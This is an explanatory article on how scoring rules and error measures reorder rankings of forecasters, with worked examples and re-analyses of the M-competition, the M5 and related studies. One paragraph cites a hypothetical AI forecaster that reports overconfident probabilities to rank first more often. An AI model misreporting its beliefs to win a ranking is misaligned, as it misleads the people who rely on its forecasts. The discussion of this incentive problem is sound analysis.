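# How the choice of scoring rule changes rankings of AI forecasters and AI capabilities

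## Scoring rules, error measures and rank reversals

Forecasting competitions and AI benchmarks rank their entrants. Meteorologists and economists have compared forecasts this way for decades, and researchers have more recently done the same with large language models, which can answer a question such as "Will this bill pass by June?" with a probability. Every such ranking depends on a formula that turns a forecast and the eventual outcome into a number. The formula is called a scoring rule when the forecast is a probability and an error measure when it is a quantity, such as next month's sales. Several formulas are accepted, and they sometimes put different entrants first. A rank reversal happens when two entrants with unchanged forecasts swap places because the formula, the weighting or the forecast used for comparison has changed.

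### Twenty events and two winners

Suppose two forecasters face the same 20 events, of which 19 happen. One says 80% every time and the other 99.9%.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over the questions. Lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, also averaged over the questions, and higher is better.

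| | Always says 80% | Always says 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, each of the 19 events that happened | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.001² = 0.000001 |
| Squared error, the event that did not | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.999² = 0.998 |
| **Brier score** (total ÷ 20) | 1.40 ÷ 20 = **0.070** | 0.998 ÷ 20 = **0.050** |
| Log, each of the 19 events that happened | ln 0.8 = −0.223 | ln 0.999 = −0.001 |
| Log, the event that did not | ln 0.2 = −1.609 | ln 0.001 = −6.908 |
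| **Log score** (total ÷ 20) | −5.849 ÷ 20 = **−0.292** | −6.927 ÷ 20 = **−0.346** |

The second forecaster wins on the Brier score but loses on the log score, where nearly all of the penalty comes from one event. The Brier penalty for a single forecast is at most 1, whereas the log penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. The second forecaster would have had a log score of −0.240, and won on both rules, if it had said 99% instead of 99.9%.

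Real forecasters sometimes answer 0% or 100%, and one such answer, if wrong, makes the log score minus infinity. Anyone using the score must first move these answers away from 0% and 100%, and *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out that there are many ways to do this and little reason to prefer one. The choice can change the ranking. Someone who said 100% to all 20 events would beat the 80% forecaster on the log score if the organisers lowered 100% to 99%, but would lose if they lowered it to 99.9%.

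*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the Brier score for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. The original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the value of today's yes/no version. The log score goes back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Some writers treat a score as a reward to maximize, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) reports that most of the recent literature treats it as a loss.

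### Honest probabilities

A flawed scoring rule can reward forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the standard definition of a proper rule in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score.

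The Brier score passes. Let *p* be the probability the forecaster believes and *f* the one reported. With probability *p* the event happens and the penalty is (1 − *f*)²; otherwise the penalty is *f*². The expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the report. The term before it is zero when *f* = *p* and positive everywhere else, so the honest report is the only optimal one. The same is true of the log score, because the expected score *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*) is highest only at *f* = *p*.

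Absolute error looks like the more natural choice, since it is just the distance between the probability and the outcome. Its expected value is

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*f* = *p* + *f*(1 − 2*p*),

which is a straight line in *f*. A straight line has its lowest point at one end. If *p* is above one half, the best report is 100%; if it is below, 0%. A forecaster who believes 70% expects an absolute error of 0.42 by saying so and 0.30 by saying 100%. Under the Brier score the same two reports have expected penalties of 0.21 and 0.30, and the bluff no longer pays. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, set out this derivation for AI forecasting, and Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, reach the same result for weather forecasts.

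Requiring a scoring rule to be proper excludes some formulas but leaves infinitely many. This requirement cannot determine which of the two forecasters above is better, because the two scores that rank them differently are both strictly proper. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats the choice among proper rules as a value judgment about how much a given change in probability matters at different points on the scale. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends fitting the score to the task and considering the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

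A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report honest probabilities, but a contestant who cares only about finishing first may do better by reporting something else. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that had to forecast the politics of 2025 in September 2024, when many answers depended on one presidential election. If the system treated one election result as certain, it would score very well or very badly, and it would rank first more often than a rival that reported honest probabilities.

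Accuracy and calibration are often reported alongside the Brier and log scores. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%. Both forecasters in the example have an accuracy of 95%, as would someone who said 51% every time, so the measure is proper but not strictly proper. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Paleka and colleagues show that a better-informed forecaster can be less well calibrated, using the example of a papal conclave with 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred does become pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is less well calibrated because one success in five is 20%, not 10%, but has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against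 0.0099, and the better log score.

### Errors in forecasts of quantities

When a forecast is a number, the simplest measure of error is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the miss. A forecaster who misses by 2 units and then by 6 has an MAE of 4. Root mean squared error (RMSE) gives large misses more influence by squaring the misses, averaging them and taking the square root. The same forecaster has an RMSE of √((4 + 36) ÷ 2) ≈ 4.47.

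RMSE gives large errors more weight than MAE does, so the two measures can rank the same forecasts differently. The textbook chapter *Error measures* gives an example in which demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. One forecast is always 11. The other alternates with demand but is always half a unit too low, and it has the lower MAE and RMSE. If demand in one month is changed from 10 to 20, the alternating forecast still has the lower MAE, 1.5 against 1.8, but the flat forecast now has the lower RMSE, 3.00 against 3.35.

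This happens because the measures reward different forecasts. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains that the mean of the possible outcomes minimises expected squared error, while the median minimises expected absolute error. The mean and median can be far apart when the data are skewed. For example, a spare part that sells in fewer than half of all months has median monthly sales of zero, so always forecasting zero gives the best MAE but is useless for stocking the part. The same problem arises with yes/no events, because their median is always 0 or 1.

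Some specialists conclude that nobody should judge one set of forecasts by several measures. Stephan Kolassa has argued that each measure needs a forecast made for it. On this view, a reversal may show only that an entrant made its forecasts for a different measure. However, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* cites work by Koutsandreas and colleagues, who found that with large samples, a wide variety of measures agreed on which methods were consistently best.

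MAE and RMSE are in the units of the data, so a product selling thousands a month will dominate an average that also includes one selling tens. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by the actual value before averaging. A forecast of 10 against an actual value of 8 is 25% off, a forecast of 8 against an actual value of 10 is 20% off, and the MAPE of the pair is 22.5%. MAPE is undefined when an actual value is zero. It also favours low forecasts, because a forecast that is too low (but not negative) can never be more than 100% off, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. *Error measures* illustrates this with a fair die. Always forecasting the average roll, 3.5, gives an expected MAPE of 71%, while always forecasting 2 gives 52%.

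Relative error divides a method's error by the error of a baseline, a simple forecast such as "no change", on the same data. In an example from Armstrong and Collopy (1992), *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, the method forecasts 120, the no-change baseline forecasts 105, and the actual value is 115. The method's error is 5 and the baseline's is 10, so the relative error is 0.5. The ratio becomes very large when the baseline is almost exactly right. To avoid this, Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the method's MAE by the average error of a no-change forecast over the earlier data used to fit the method. That average is zero only if the earlier series never changed.

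### Four choices behind an order

The formula is the most visible choice in a ranking. Three others can change the order while the formula stays the same.

Rankings can depend on how much weight each question gets. Most averages weight every question equally, so the mix of questions chosen for the set determines how much each type counts. Paleka and colleagues describe a set with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips has a Brier score of about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events but cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.1 and wins, since lower scores are better. If coin flips made up less than about 32% of the set, the expert on rare events would win instead.

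The choice of baseline can also change rankings. Probability forecasts are usually compared with a baseline using a skill score, which measures proportional improvement over the baseline's score. Brier's original ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better. Forecasting the actual frequency of rain, 30%, every day would have scored 0.42, so the skill score is 1 − 0.19 ÷ 0.42 = 0.55. Using skill scores can change the order when entrants answer different questions, but not when they all answer the same questions and the organisers divide every total by the same baseline total. Forecasters who choose their own questions can lower their Brier scores by picking easy ones, so many comparisons adjust for difficulty, for instance by comparing each forecast's score with the average score on that question.

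Changing the baseline can also change the ranking of methods tested on identical data, if the measure divides each error by the baseline's error on the same item before averaging. Suppose method A misses by 5 on one series and 10 on another, and method B misses by 10 and 5. Against a baseline that misses by 10 and 20, A's relative errors are 0.5 and 0.5, averaging 0.50, and B's are 1.0 and 0.25, averaging 0.625, so A ranks first. Against a baseline that misses by 20 and 10, the two averages swap and B ranks first.

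This reversal also depends on the last choice, how the items are averaged. The geometric mean multiplies *n* ratios together and takes the *n*th root. A and B have the same geometric mean, 0.50, against either baseline, because the baseline's errors cancel when one compares the two methods. That is a strong argument for the geometric mean, but one very small ratio can dominate it. A method with relative errors of 0.01, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5 does worse than the baseline on three series out of four, yet its geometric mean is 0.43. A method with a relative error of 0.8 on every series ranks below it on the geometric mean but well above it on the arithmetic mean, 0.80 to 1.13. Armstrong and Collopy limited the effect of extreme ratios by replacing those below 0.01 with 0.01 and those above 10 with 10. The median is less sensitive to extremes, though it ignores how large they are.

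### Comparing two orders

Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. Spearman's version runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). With no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)], where *d* is the difference between an entrant's two ranks and *n* is the number of entrants. Two rankings can have a high rank correlation and still have different winners. If the top two of four entrants swap places and the others stay put, the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8. With eleven entrants, the same swap gives 0.99.

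Armstrong and Collopy use the statistic to compare the rankings that different measures give on the same data, which shows how much the choice of measure matters. They also use it to compare the rankings that one measure gives on different but comparable samples, which shows rank stability. The first result is hard to interpret without the second, because if a measure's rankings change from one sample to the next, their differences from another measure's rankings may be mostly noise.

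The bootstrap estimates the noise in a ranking from a single set of results. The analyst draws questions at random from the original set, putting each one back, until the new set is as large as the original, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then recomputes the ranking, repeats the process thousands of times, and counts how often each entrant comes first. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) studies this use of the method.

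For the 20 events at the start, the proportions follow from simple probability. The one event that did not happen is missing from 36% of the resampled sets, and the 99.9% forecaster wins on both scores in those sets. It appears once or twice in another 57%, where the 99.9% forecaster wins on the Brier score and the 80% forecaster wins on the log score, as in the original set. It appears three or more times in the remaining 8%, where the 80% forecaster wins on both. The 99.9% forecaster therefore leads on the Brier score in 92% of the sets, although by just 0.0002 in a fifth of those. The 80% forecaster leads on the log score in only 64% of the sets.

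## The first M-competition under six error measures

In 1982 Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher at the business school INSEAD, and eight colleagues published *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, which reported the results of a contest among methods that forecast a series of numbers from its own past values. Forecasters now call it the first M-competition. The contest used 1,001 series (181 yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly) on companies, industries, national economies and populations. The researchers held back the last 6 values of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series. Experts fitted their methods to the remaining values and forecast the missing ones.

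The competition tested 21 methods on all 1,001 series and three more on a sample of 111. One of those three, the Box–Jenkins method, took over an hour per series. The simplest method predicted no change. Several others were versions of exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight.

The organisers reported five measures: MAPE, the median percentage error, each method's average rank, how often one method beat another, and mean squared error (MSE), which is RMSE before the square root and so ranks methods in the same order. They declined to name a winner because, they argued, there is no best forecasting method, just as there is no best car. They also noted that a method's performance sometimes differed considerably between measures. *M1 competition*, a later summary from the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center (MOFC), lists this variation among the contest's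 four main conclusions.

Another of those conclusions, that averaging several methods beats using them individually, depends on the measure. One entry was the simple average of six other methods' forecasts. Everette Gardner, a US Navy officer, examined it in Armstrong and Lusk (1983), *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, a collection of responses to the results. This entry beat its components on MAPE and average rank. On MSE, three of the six components consistently beat it, because two of the others made large errors that made the combined forecast worse.

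### Five series out of 1,001

Gardner also pointed out that Bayesian forecasting had the best MSE but was mediocre on the other error measures. This method keeps a running estimate of the probability that a series has just changed its level or slope. According to Armstrong and Collopy, Zellner (1986), in *A tale of forecasting 1001 series*, called it the most accurate method in the competition because it had the lowest RMSE.

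Squared error gives far more weight to series with large numbers. A 10% miss on a series that runs at about 1,000,000 adds 10 billion to the total squared error, while a 10% miss on a series that runs at about 100 adds 100, so one such miss on the large series counts as much as 100 million on the small one. The statistician Chris Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE ranking. Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, likewise concluded that good MSE results in the competition came solely from a small number of series and arose from their scale. The Bayesian method therefore came first because of a few series with very large numbers. Restating those series in thousands could have changed the winner, even with the same forecasts.

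In the 1982 results, rankings by MSE were less consistent between the full set of 1,001 series and the sample of 111 than rankings by the other four measures. Automatic AEP, for example, was among the best methods by MSE on the full set and among the worst on the sample. The Bayesian method ranked first by MSE on both, but this is weak confirmation of its lead because the 111 series were part of the 1,001.

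RMSE was popular at the time, which made the mistake easy to make. In a 1982 survey of 145 forecasting experts, practitioners chose it more often than any other measure for comparing methods, and academics preferred it even more strongly.

### How stable each ranking was

Armstrong and Collopy wanted to know which error measure ranked forecasting methods most dependably. Using the competition's existing forecasts, they ranked 11 methods on 90 annual series and 13 methods on 101 quarterly series, with each of six measures. RMSE, MAPE and the median absolute percentage error (MdAPE) use only the method's own errors. The other three use the relative absolute error (RAE), which is the method's absolute error on a series divided by that of a no-change forecast. The GMRAE is the geometric mean of these ratios over all series, and the MdRAE is their median. Percent Better is the percentage of series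 on which the ratio is below 1.

To test rank stability, Armstrong and Collopy divided the annual series into five groups of 18 and the quarterly series into five groups of about 20. They ranked the methods within each group and averaged the rank correlations over the ten pairs of groups.

| Measure | Average | One year ahead | Six years ahead | One quarter ahead | Eight quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
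| Percent Better | **0.70** | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| MdRAE | **0.58** | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| GMRAE | **0.53** | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| MAPE | **0.50** | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| MdAPE | **0.40** | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| RMSE | **0.20** | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.14 | −0.13 |

RMSE was the least stable measure, because its ranking of methods in one group of series was a poor guide to its ranking in another. The three measures based on the no-change forecast were the most stable on average, but for GMRAE and MdRAE the advantage came entirely from the annual data. On quarterly series, both were less stable than MAPE. A stable measure isn't necessarily a good one, because a constant bias can skew its rankings the same way every time. MAPE, for example, favours low forecasts.

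Armstrong and Collopy estimated how many series each measure would need to do as well as Percent Better does with 18, for forecasts one year ahead. They got 18 for GMRAE, 19 for MdRAE, 49 for MAPE, 55 for MdAPE and 170 for RMSE. These figures are rough because Armstrong and Collopy entered the number of series into a significance formula that calls for the number of items ranked, which was 11 methods. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how a test's reliability grows with its length, gives about 19, 22, 85, 96 and 233 respectively. The measures rank in the same order, and RMSE needs more than ten times as many series as GMRAE or MdRAE.

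### How much of the disagreement was noise

On one group of 18 annual series, the six measures often ranked the methods differently. For forecasts one year ahead, the rank correlation averaged 0.34 across the 15 pairs of measures. The correlation was only 0.03 between RMSE and GMRAE, and −0.31 between RMSE and MdRAE, so methods that ranked high on RMSE tended to rank low on MdRAE. With only 11 methods, though, the standard error is about 0.32, so two unrelated rankings would often have a correlation that far from zero by chance.

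On all 90 annual series, the average correlation was 0.68. Twelve of the 15 correlations were higher than on 18 series, and the one between RMSE and MdRAE rose from −0.31 to 0.79. Armstrong and Collopy reasoned that if the measures captured unrelated qualities, more data would not make their rankings agree more. Much of the disagreement on 18 series was therefore noise from having too little data, which an analyst might have mistaken for a real difference between the measures.

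Most of the remaining disagreement involved Percent Better. On 90 series, its correlations with the other five measures averaged only 0.43, while their correlations with one another averaged 0.80. More data would probably not close this gap, because Percent Better already had the most stable rankings of the six. It differs because it ignores the size of errors. Suppose method A has relative errors of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 3 on four series, and method B has 0.2, 0.3, 1.1 and 1.1. A wins on Percent Better, 75% to 50%, but B wins on GMRAE, 0.52 to 1.22, because its gains are large and its losses small.

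Armstrong and Collopy treated agreement with the other measures as a sign that a measure was valid. They averaged the six rankings into a consensus ranking and compared each measure's ranking with it. The correlation with the consensus was 0.62 for RMSE, 0.69 for Percent Better, and between 0.88 and 0.90 for the other four. This test is partly circular, since each measure supplied a sixth of the consensus, and it penalises any measure designed to capture something different from the others.

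Two other forecasters made a similar objection in commentaries published in 1992 alongside Armstrong and Collopy's reply, *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures*. Dennis Ahlburg, who worked on population forecasts, said he would give consensus less weight. Robert Fildes, who had published a companion study of error measures using data from a telephone company, argued that agreement among measures is evidence more about the data than about whether a measure is valid. He wrote that if two well-behaved measures disagree, researchers should report the disagreement and keep both.

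### Objections to relative errors

Armstrong and Collopy concluded that nobody should use RMSE to compare methods across series. They recommended MdRAE for choosing among methods when there are few series and MdAPE when there are many. They preferred GMRAE for tuning a single method, because a median often stays the same when a small adjustment improves the forecasts.

Relative errors are a poor guide to the consequences of a mistake. Cutting an error from 40 units to 20 improves the RAE as much as cutting it from 10 to 5, though the first change reduces a warehouse's error by four times as many units. Armstrong and Collopy accepted this and rated the relative measures poor, and RMSE good, for their connection to decisions. Gardner had already defended squared error for the same reason. A factory cannot expand quickly enough to meet demand that it badly underestimated, and managers set safety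 stocks according to how large forecast errors tend to be.

That argument works for one product, or for several measured in comparable units. It does not justify the M-competition's RMSE ranking, which added squared errors in company sales to squared errors in national output, because that total does not correspond to the costs anyone would face. Armstrong and Collopy limited their advice to comparisons across many series, and said that for a single series the measure should depend on the decision being made.

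Another objection to the RAE is that it becomes enormous when the no-change forecast is almost right. Between 2% and 4% of the ratios in the study lay outside the limits of 0.01 and 10 that Armstrong and Collopy set. They also tried adding up each method's errors over all the periods ahead before dividing by the baseline's total. This reduced the share of extreme ratios to below 1%, but for forecasts one period ahead, the average correlation between the rankings from small groups of series and the full-sample ranking fell from 0.77 to 0.51.

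Stephen Taylor, who studied financial markets, wrote in the 1992 commentaries that finance researchers would hesitate to trim extreme errors, because dramatic price changes are real and have practical consequences. Fildes replied that a simple summary may require leaving such cases out, but that analysts should still examine them.

Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy rejected the search for a best measure as "doomed to failure". They wanted analysts to study how forecasts and outcomes vary together, which shows, for example, whether a method is biased or distinguishes high values from low ones. Armstrong and Collopy replied that people given many statistics may pick those that confirm what they already believe. They said this had happened after the M-competition, when its own authors cited different error measures to support their positions. They recommended choosing the measure in advance and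 justifying the choice. Ahlburg had found that none of 17 papers on population forecasting explained its choice of measure.

This reply addresses a real danger, but a measure chosen in advance can still be the wrong one. Winkler and Murphy's approach can show why two methods differ, which a single number cannot. Researchers can follow both proposals by naming in advance the measure that will decide the ranking and then reporting the others.

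The commentators also questioned how far the findings extend. Patrick Thompson noted that the organisers had not drawn the 1,001 series at random from any defined population, so statistical tests on them apply only to those series. Armstrong and Collopy answered that their conclusions about forecasting methods had held up on four other data sets, although they had not repeated the study of error measures. Fildes added that the competition used only one starting date for each series' forecasts. With one starting date, even a large number of series will not show whether the order of methods changes from year to year.

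In 1993 Clements and Hendry proposed a generalised form of squared error whose rankings stay the same when the series are linearly transformed. Fildes, in *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods*, objected that judging a measure by this property ignored other important criteria.

### Fitting a method to the measure

A method fitted to minimise squared error might be at a disadvantage in a contest scored on absolute or percentage error. This concern underlies Kolassa's view that each measure needs its own forecast. Fildes and Makridakis doubted that this mismatch mattered in forecasting competitions. The same forecast serves many purposes, so matching it to all of them is impractical, and they saw little evidence that matching would change how methods compare.

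In *Exponential smoothing*, Makridakis and Hibon (1991) tested this on the 1,001 series. They fitted three smoothing methods by minimising five functions of the error, including absolute, percentage and squared error, and scored the forecasts on data not used in the fitting. For single smoothing, which assumes no trend, the choice of function changed the average MAPE by at most 0.3 percentage points.

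Holt's method, which extends the latest trend in a straight line, was much more sensitive. Depending on the starting values, its MAPE ranged from 18.7% to 22.8% when fitted on squared error, and from 21.6% to 30.5% when fitted on the median error. The added error came mainly from forecasts more than six periods ahead, because an error in the estimated trend grows with each period.

With the most common starting values, Holt's method had the highest MAPE of the three methods under all five fitting criteria. Single smoothing and the third method, which gradually flattens the trend, were almost tied, and their order depended on the fitting criterion. The third method had a MAPE of 16.8%, against 16.9% for single smoothing, when both were fitted on percentage error, but 17.4% against 16.9% when both were fitted on the median error.

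Fitting a method on the same measure used to score it did not always help, either. With the same starting values, the flattened-trend method had an average absolute error of 13,400 when fitted on absolute error and 12,200 when fitted on squared error. Those averages are in raw units, so large series dominate them. The experiment supports Fildes and Makridakis's view when simple methods' scores differ clearly, but not when the scores are close. It also provides little evidence about data as skewed as the spare-part sales described earlier.

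### Scaling errors by past changes

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler recommended none of the measures used in the M-competition. Their main complaint was that most of these measures, and the ones Armstrong and Collopy favoured, fail on ordinary data. They gave three examples: a series with equal consecutive values from a later M-competition, monthly returns on Disney shares, and sales of a lubricant, which were zero in some months. Percentage errors fail when the value is zero, and relative errors fail when it has not changed. Percent Better avoids the problem, but they rejected it because it ignores the size of errors.

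They also noted that a relative error has no defined mean and an infinite variance. This is a serious objection to using the arithmetic mean of such ratios, but Armstrong and Collopy had used the geometric mean and the median.

Hyndman and Koehler's alternative was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). If *Y*₁ to *Y*ₙ are the values used to fit the method, then

MASE = (average absolute error of the forecasts) ÷ [(|*Y*₂ − *Y*₁| + … + |*Y*ₙ − *Y*ₙ₋₁|) ÷ (*n* − 1)].

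Suppose the past values are 10, 12, 11, 14 and 13. The absolute changes are 2, 1, 3 and 1, which average 1.75. If a method's next two forecasts miss by 3 and 4, its average error is 3.5 and its MASE is 3.5/1.75 = 2. If the next value were 13 again, the no-change forecast would be perfect and the RAE for that period would be infinite, but the denominator of the MASE would still be 1.75.

MASE removes the units and rarely involves division by zero, but it does not measure costs any better than the RAE does. It is also easy to misread, because its denominator is the error of a no-change forecast one period ahead. A MASE of 2 for a forecast six years ahead therefore does not mean that the method did worse than predicting no change over six years. Leaderboards of pretrained time-series models still use scaled and relative errors.

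On any one series, MASE ranks methods as MAE does, because it divides every method's error by the same number. Across series, MASE gives more weight to each unit of error on series that moved less in the past. A series that was almost flat for years and then jumped can give every method a huge scaled error, and a few such series can decide the ranking.

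## Weighting large and small series in the M5 and the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub

A few series with very large numbers decided the 1982 ranking by RMSE, though nobody had intended that. Organisers can also give large series more influence on purpose, as they did in the M5, a 2020 contest to forecast sales at the US retailer Walmart. The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which began collecting predictions of cases and deaths in 2021, used a score that had a similar effect. Researchers later re-ranked the entrants in both, giving small series more weight, and some entrants' ranks changed a lot.

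### The official M5 score

The M5 ran on the data-science contest website Kaggle. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, report that 5,507 teams took part. Each team forecast 28 days of unit sales for 3,049 products in ten stores, which makes 30,490 product-store series. The organisers added these forecasts up by product, department, category, store and state to get 11 further levels. The highest level is a single series of Walmart's total sales in the data. The 12 levels contain 42,840 series.

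The M5's official measure is the weighted root mean squared scaled error. For each series, the organisers averaged the squared errors over the 28 days, divided by the average squared day-to-day change in past sales, and took the square root. This is the squared counterpart of MASE. For example, if past values are 10, 12, 11, 14 and 13 and two forecasts are off by 3 and 4, the average squared error is 12.5, the average squared change is 3.75, and the scaled error is √(12.5 ÷ 3.75) = 1.83. The organisers used squares because many products sell nothing on most days, so absolute errors would have favoured forecasts close to zero.

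A team's score is the weighted sum of its scaled errors. Each series' weight is its share of dollar sales in the 28 days before the test, divided by 12. A series with 6% of sales has a weight of 0.06 ÷ 12 = 0.005, so a scaled error of 1.83 adds about 0.009 to the team's score.

Each level thus has a twelfth of the weight, however many series it contains. The single series for total sales counts as much as all 30,490 product-store series together, and the top nine levels, with only 154 series, make up 75% of the score. The organisers argued that a retailer most needs accurate forecasts for the series that earn it the most money. They weighted the levels equally because the contest did not model any particular business decision.

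The organisers also compared the top 50 teams and the best benchmark, an exponential smoothing method, without these weights. They ranked the 51 entries on each of the 42,840 series and averaged the ranks.

| Team | Official rank | Error, total sales | Error, product-store level | Rank with all series equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YJ_STU | 1 | 0.199 | 0.884 | 13 |
| Matthias | 2 | 0.186 | 0.907 | 48 |
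| mf | 3 | 0.236 | 0.875 | 6 |
| SHJ | 8 | 0.279 | 0.878 | 1 |
| golubyatniks | 48 | 0.359 | 0.879 | 5 |

The runner-up beat the benchmark by 21% on the official score but fell below it on average rank. An average of ranks ignores both dollar sales and the size of the errors, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting by sales. But the official scores for each level show the same pattern. The runner-up had the lowest error of the 50 teams at four of the upper levels and came 48th or 49th at the bottom three.

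The upper levels also affected the ranking more than their weights alone would, because the teams' errors varied more there. Among the top 50 teams, errors ranged from 0.162 to 0.359 on total sales but only from 0.875 to 0.912 at the product-store level, so a team could gain or lose about five times as much on total sales even though the two levels had equal weight.

The size of the winner's lead also depended on the aggregation level. The winner's official score was 22% better than the benchmark's, but *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021), a study of retail forecasting, puts the same method's advantage at about 3% for product-store forecasts. On average, the top 50 teams improved on the benchmark by 40% for total sales and by 3% at the bottom three levels.

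### Ranking the teams on random halves

Armstrong and Collopy compared small groups of series to test whether a measure ranks methods consistently. In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) extended this test to any datasets similar enough that an analyst would expect a result from one to hold for the others.

The researchers split the 30,490 product-store series at random into two halves, ranked the teams on each half, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They averaged this correlation over 76 splits. Two of the alternative measures are percentage errors. Symmetric percentage error divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. Weighted percentage error divides the sum of a series' absolute errors by the sum of its actual sales.

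| Measure | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official M5 score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Same scaled error, no sales weights | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Absolute error with sales weights | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Symmetric percentage error | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Weighted percentage error | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

For the top five teams, removing the sales weights doubled the stability of the official measure, from 0.29 to 0.58. MASE, which uses absolute errors, also scored 0.58, so squaring the errors probably did not cause the instability. The two percentage errors divide by sales in the test period, while MASE and the official measure divide by past changes in sales. Hewamalage and colleagues suspect that this difference in divisors explains much of the remaining gap in stability, though they say the effect may be specific to the M5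 data.

The figure of 0.29 probably exaggerates the weakness of the official measure. It covers the top five teams on that measure, whose scores were very close, from 0.520 to 0.536, with third, fourth and fifth place equal to three decimals. Near-ties are hard to order consistently on any measure, and the same five teams may have been further apart on the other measures. The top 50 teams give a fairer comparison, and there the gap is smaller, with 0.56 for the official measure against 0.80 and 0.88 for the others.

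The instability came largely from combining levels. Among the top 50, the official measure had a stability of 0.93 at each of the bottom three levels and at least 0.60 at every other level, but only 0.56 when all 12 levels were combined. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest that combining the levels makes the order less predictable because different levels favour different teams.

Counting all 42,840 series equally almost removed the problem. The unweighted scaled error and both percentage errors had a stability of 1.00 for the top five. But the 154 upper-level series make up only 0.4% of that average, so a retailer that cares about store or national totals would learn little from it. Hewamalage and colleagues looked for a compromise using only the top and bottom levels. Giving total sales about 5% of the weight made the top-50 ranking only slightly less stable, and total sales still counted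 roughly 1,500 times as much as an average product-store series.

### The first and last fourteen days

Random halves cover the same 28 days, so an unusual week affects both. To test stability over time, Hewamalage and colleagues ranked the top 50 teams on the first 14 days and again on the last 14. Under the official measure, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.14, which they interpreted as teams that did better in the first two weeks doing worse in the second two.

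The evidence is too weak to support that. With 50 teams the standard error is about 0.14, so the result is consistent with no relationship. All nine measures gave correlations between −0.20 and 0.10. Selecting the top 50 teams on their total also pushes the correlation down, because a team with a poor first fortnight could make the top 50 only by doing well in the second, and vice versa. Forecasts for the second fortnight are also made further ahead, as the researchers acknowledge, and some methods may be better at longer horizons.

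Product-store rankings were much steadier. Under the official measure, their correlation between the two fortnights was 0.74, so the instability again came from the totals.

In *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, Ma and Fildes (2021) avoided the selection problem by building five forecasting models themselves and testing them on five successive 28-day periods. Three of the models used LightGBM, the decision-tree software behind most of the leading entries. Two of the LightGBM models predicted sales for every product-store series and added up the results. The recursive model predicted one day at a time and fed each prediction into the next, while the other predicted all 28 days directly.

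At the product-store level, the recursive model came first in all five periods and the direct model came second in four. For total sales, the recursive model came first in the period that Kaggle used for its practice leaderboard, with an error of 0.213, and last in the period that decided the prizes, with 0.537. Between the same two periods, the direct model went from last (0.565) to first (0.188). Its overall score in the deciding period, 0.510, would have beaten the contest winner's, but in the other four periods it scored between 0.515 and 0.683. A team that used a similar method was surprised to finish fourth, because its scores in earlier periods had mostly been poor.

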